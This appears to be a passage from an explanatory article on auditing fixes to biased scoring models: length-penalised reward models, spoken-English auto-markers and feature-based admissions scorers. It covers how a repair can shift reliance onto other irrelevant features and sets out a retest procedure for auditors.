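| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
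|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length and confidence are positively correlated in the published proof but negatively correlated in this table, so confidence falls in the proof and rises in the table. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, even a reduction, which is broader than the word's usual meaning.

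The audit answers and the reward model are the same in all four cases, and only the starting chatbot differs. Even a paired test on the reward model couldn't tell the cases apart, because the model's weight on confidence is 1 before and after the repair. But in the club example, the scorer came to depend on a new feature, and a paired test on the club would detect that.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. It also assumes that the audit answers do not come from the original chatbot. If they do, and the auditor knows β, the auditor can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the original chatbot rarely gives. The theorem does not apply to a résumé scorer that is not used to train another model.

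To tell the outcomes apart, an auditor needs answers from chatbots trained with the original score and from chatbots trained with the repaired one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring true quality and every listed irrelevant feature in both sets of answers is enough. This is nearly true by definition because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, someone still has to judge quality and write the list, and the auditor will miss a bias that moves to an unlisted feature.

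### Substitution in practice

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a fine-tuned reward model from Skywork, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. An auditor who checked only these two results would have concluded that the fix worked.

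But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and the experiment doesn't show that one change led to the other. Shorter answers may have given the model less text in which to work out the facts.

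They also retested a published method that fits a curve relating score to length and subtracts it. When answers to different questions were pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same question. Within questions, the scores of all four newer models fell with length after the correction, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

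Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained models' answers, but not whether the models' dependence on other irrelevant features had changed.

### Matching the human markers

Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, tried to reduce a marker's dependence on length without removing it altogether. They fine-tuned one model to mark learners' spoken English from transcripts and another to mark it from audio. For the transcripts, training minimised

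loss = −ρ(score, human score) + λ·ρ(score, word count),

where ρ is the rank correlation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives rank correlations before they added the penalty, with a prompted model for comparison.

| Correlation with | Human scores | Fine-tuned marker | Prompted Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 1 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| Word count | 0.659 | 0.874 | 0.733 |
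| Number of different words | 0.680 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| Speech recogniser's confidence | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.719 |

The transcript marker's correlation with word count fell to the level seen in human scores when the penalty strength, λ, was about 0.13. The audio model was penalised for its correlation with speaking time and needed a λ of about 0.17 to reach the human level. The researchers describe the transcript marker's agreement with human scores at that point as "competitive" and the audio model's loss of agreement as moderate, but they plot the loss without giving a figure. Stronger penalties reduced agreement more sharply.

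They checked two other features to see what else the penalty had changed. The number of different words, which has a correlation of 0.953 with word count, lost influence as word count did. The speech recogniser's confidence, which depends partly on how clearly someone speaks, kept its correlation with the scores until the penalty became large. These checks would show whether the scorer had come to depend more on either feature, which a test of word count alone could miss.

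The human correlation is a questionable target, however. Human scores contain noise, which weakens their correlation with everything. For the best possible predictor of those scores, and any feature it can read from its input,

correlation of prediction with feature = (correlation of human score with feature) / (correlation of prediction with human score).

For word count this gives 0.659/0.761, or 0.87, almost exactly the fine-tuned marker's correlation. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. A correlation above the human level therefore isn't enough to show that a marker relies too much on length. Qwen's result is better evidence, because Qwen agreed with human markers almost as well while tracking word count less closely. Gao and colleagues did not test the dependence directly by lengthening answers and marking them again.

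### Letting the scorer see only relevant features

Isley and colleagues chose the features that should matter instead of deleting irrelevant ones. With admissions staff, they listed 396, such as grades in particular courses, work history and the strength of recommendation letters. They prompted GPT-5 models to rate each application on this list and used a regression to weight the features. The GPT-5 models were not fine-tuned to score applications, but the regression was trained on ratings.

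To test whether this keeps out bias in the ratings, they treated the real admissions scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as the truth and added bias to them. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They then trained regressions on the altered scores and ran a paired test that changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender.

For the regression that used ordinary text embeddings, the male version's advantage closely followed

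advantage = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

With b at 2.5, that is about 3.9 points, and almost no women would have been among the top 20% of applicants. With the 396 features, the advantage stayed close to zero at every level of planted bias. The highest-ranked applicants also had better true scores than those chosen by any other method tested, including one that averaged the male and female versions.

How much accuracy a fix loses depends on which scores its predictions are compared with. The regression on expert features predicted the biased ratings less accurately than the one on text embeddings, but predicted the original scores more accurately. An employer would normally have only the biased ratings, so a successful fix could look like a loss of accuracy. This also happens in the rowing example, where ignoring the hobby slightly raises the squared error.

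These conditions favoured the expert features because the staff who helped choose them work for the programme whose scores were treated as the truth, and because the planted bias depended only on gender. If raters instead undervalued something that more women do, such as public service, the regression could learn to give it too little weight. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Even with a list of relevant features, someone must still decide whether captaining a rowing crew counts as leadership, though the auditor would at least know which feature to examine.

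### A retest procedure

An auditor checking a repair to the rowing scorer could take four steps.

1. Repeat the original paired test on new résumés, with the same placebo edits. If adding rowing still raises the score, the repair is incomplete. If it now lowers the score, the repair has overcorrected, which can happen after retraining on counterfactual pairs that always put the feature in the worse text. Pairs that differ in a real qualification show whether the scorer still recognises good candidates.

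2. Run paired tests on features that accompany rowing. To find them, train a simple model to predict rowing from résumés without the rowing line, and see which words it uses. Compare each feature's effect before and after the repair.

3. Score fresh résumés in which rowing no longer goes with competence. Rowers and other applicants in this sample should be equally competent and have equally good evidence, but the rowers should belong to the club as often as usual. The judgments of competence should come from something like a work test, not from the recruiters whose ratings caused the problem.

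4. If the score trains another model, train that model briefly with the old score and with the repaired one, then compare the outputs. For a chatbot, measure the quality of the answers and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with two different starting models.

The third step would detect the scorer's dependence on the club. Suppose half of the sample has good evidence and rowing is equally common at every level of evidence and competence. The retrained scorer gives rowers an average of 63.5 points and other applicants 46.9, although a paired test on rowing finds no difference. A scorer that ignored both rowing and the club would give the two groups the same average.

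In the second step, Alavi continues the search until no edit moves the score more than a placebo does. Counting only changed decisions can miss shortcuts, because two of them can together outweigh an applicant's qualifications even when changing either one alone reverses no decision.

The fourth step can change which repair looks best. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) repaired fine-tuned reward models by setting neurons linked to five features, including length and the number of paragraphs, to fixed activation values. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, this barely changed one reward model's accuracy (77.9% to 78.0%), while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. But a Llama model trained with the neuron repair beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 51.2% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the unrepaired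 score and 46.9% for the length penalty. When the win rates were adjusted for length, the length penalty did better (44.0%) than the neuron repair (39.5%).

Each round of repair also needs new test data. An auditor who keeps adjusting the scorer until it passes on the same 200 résumés may have fixed it only for those résumés. Alavi derives a statistical limit on a repaired model's errors. The limit holds only if the test data played no part in the repair and a person checks a sample of the edits. Even then, it covers only the kinds of edit that the auditor tested.
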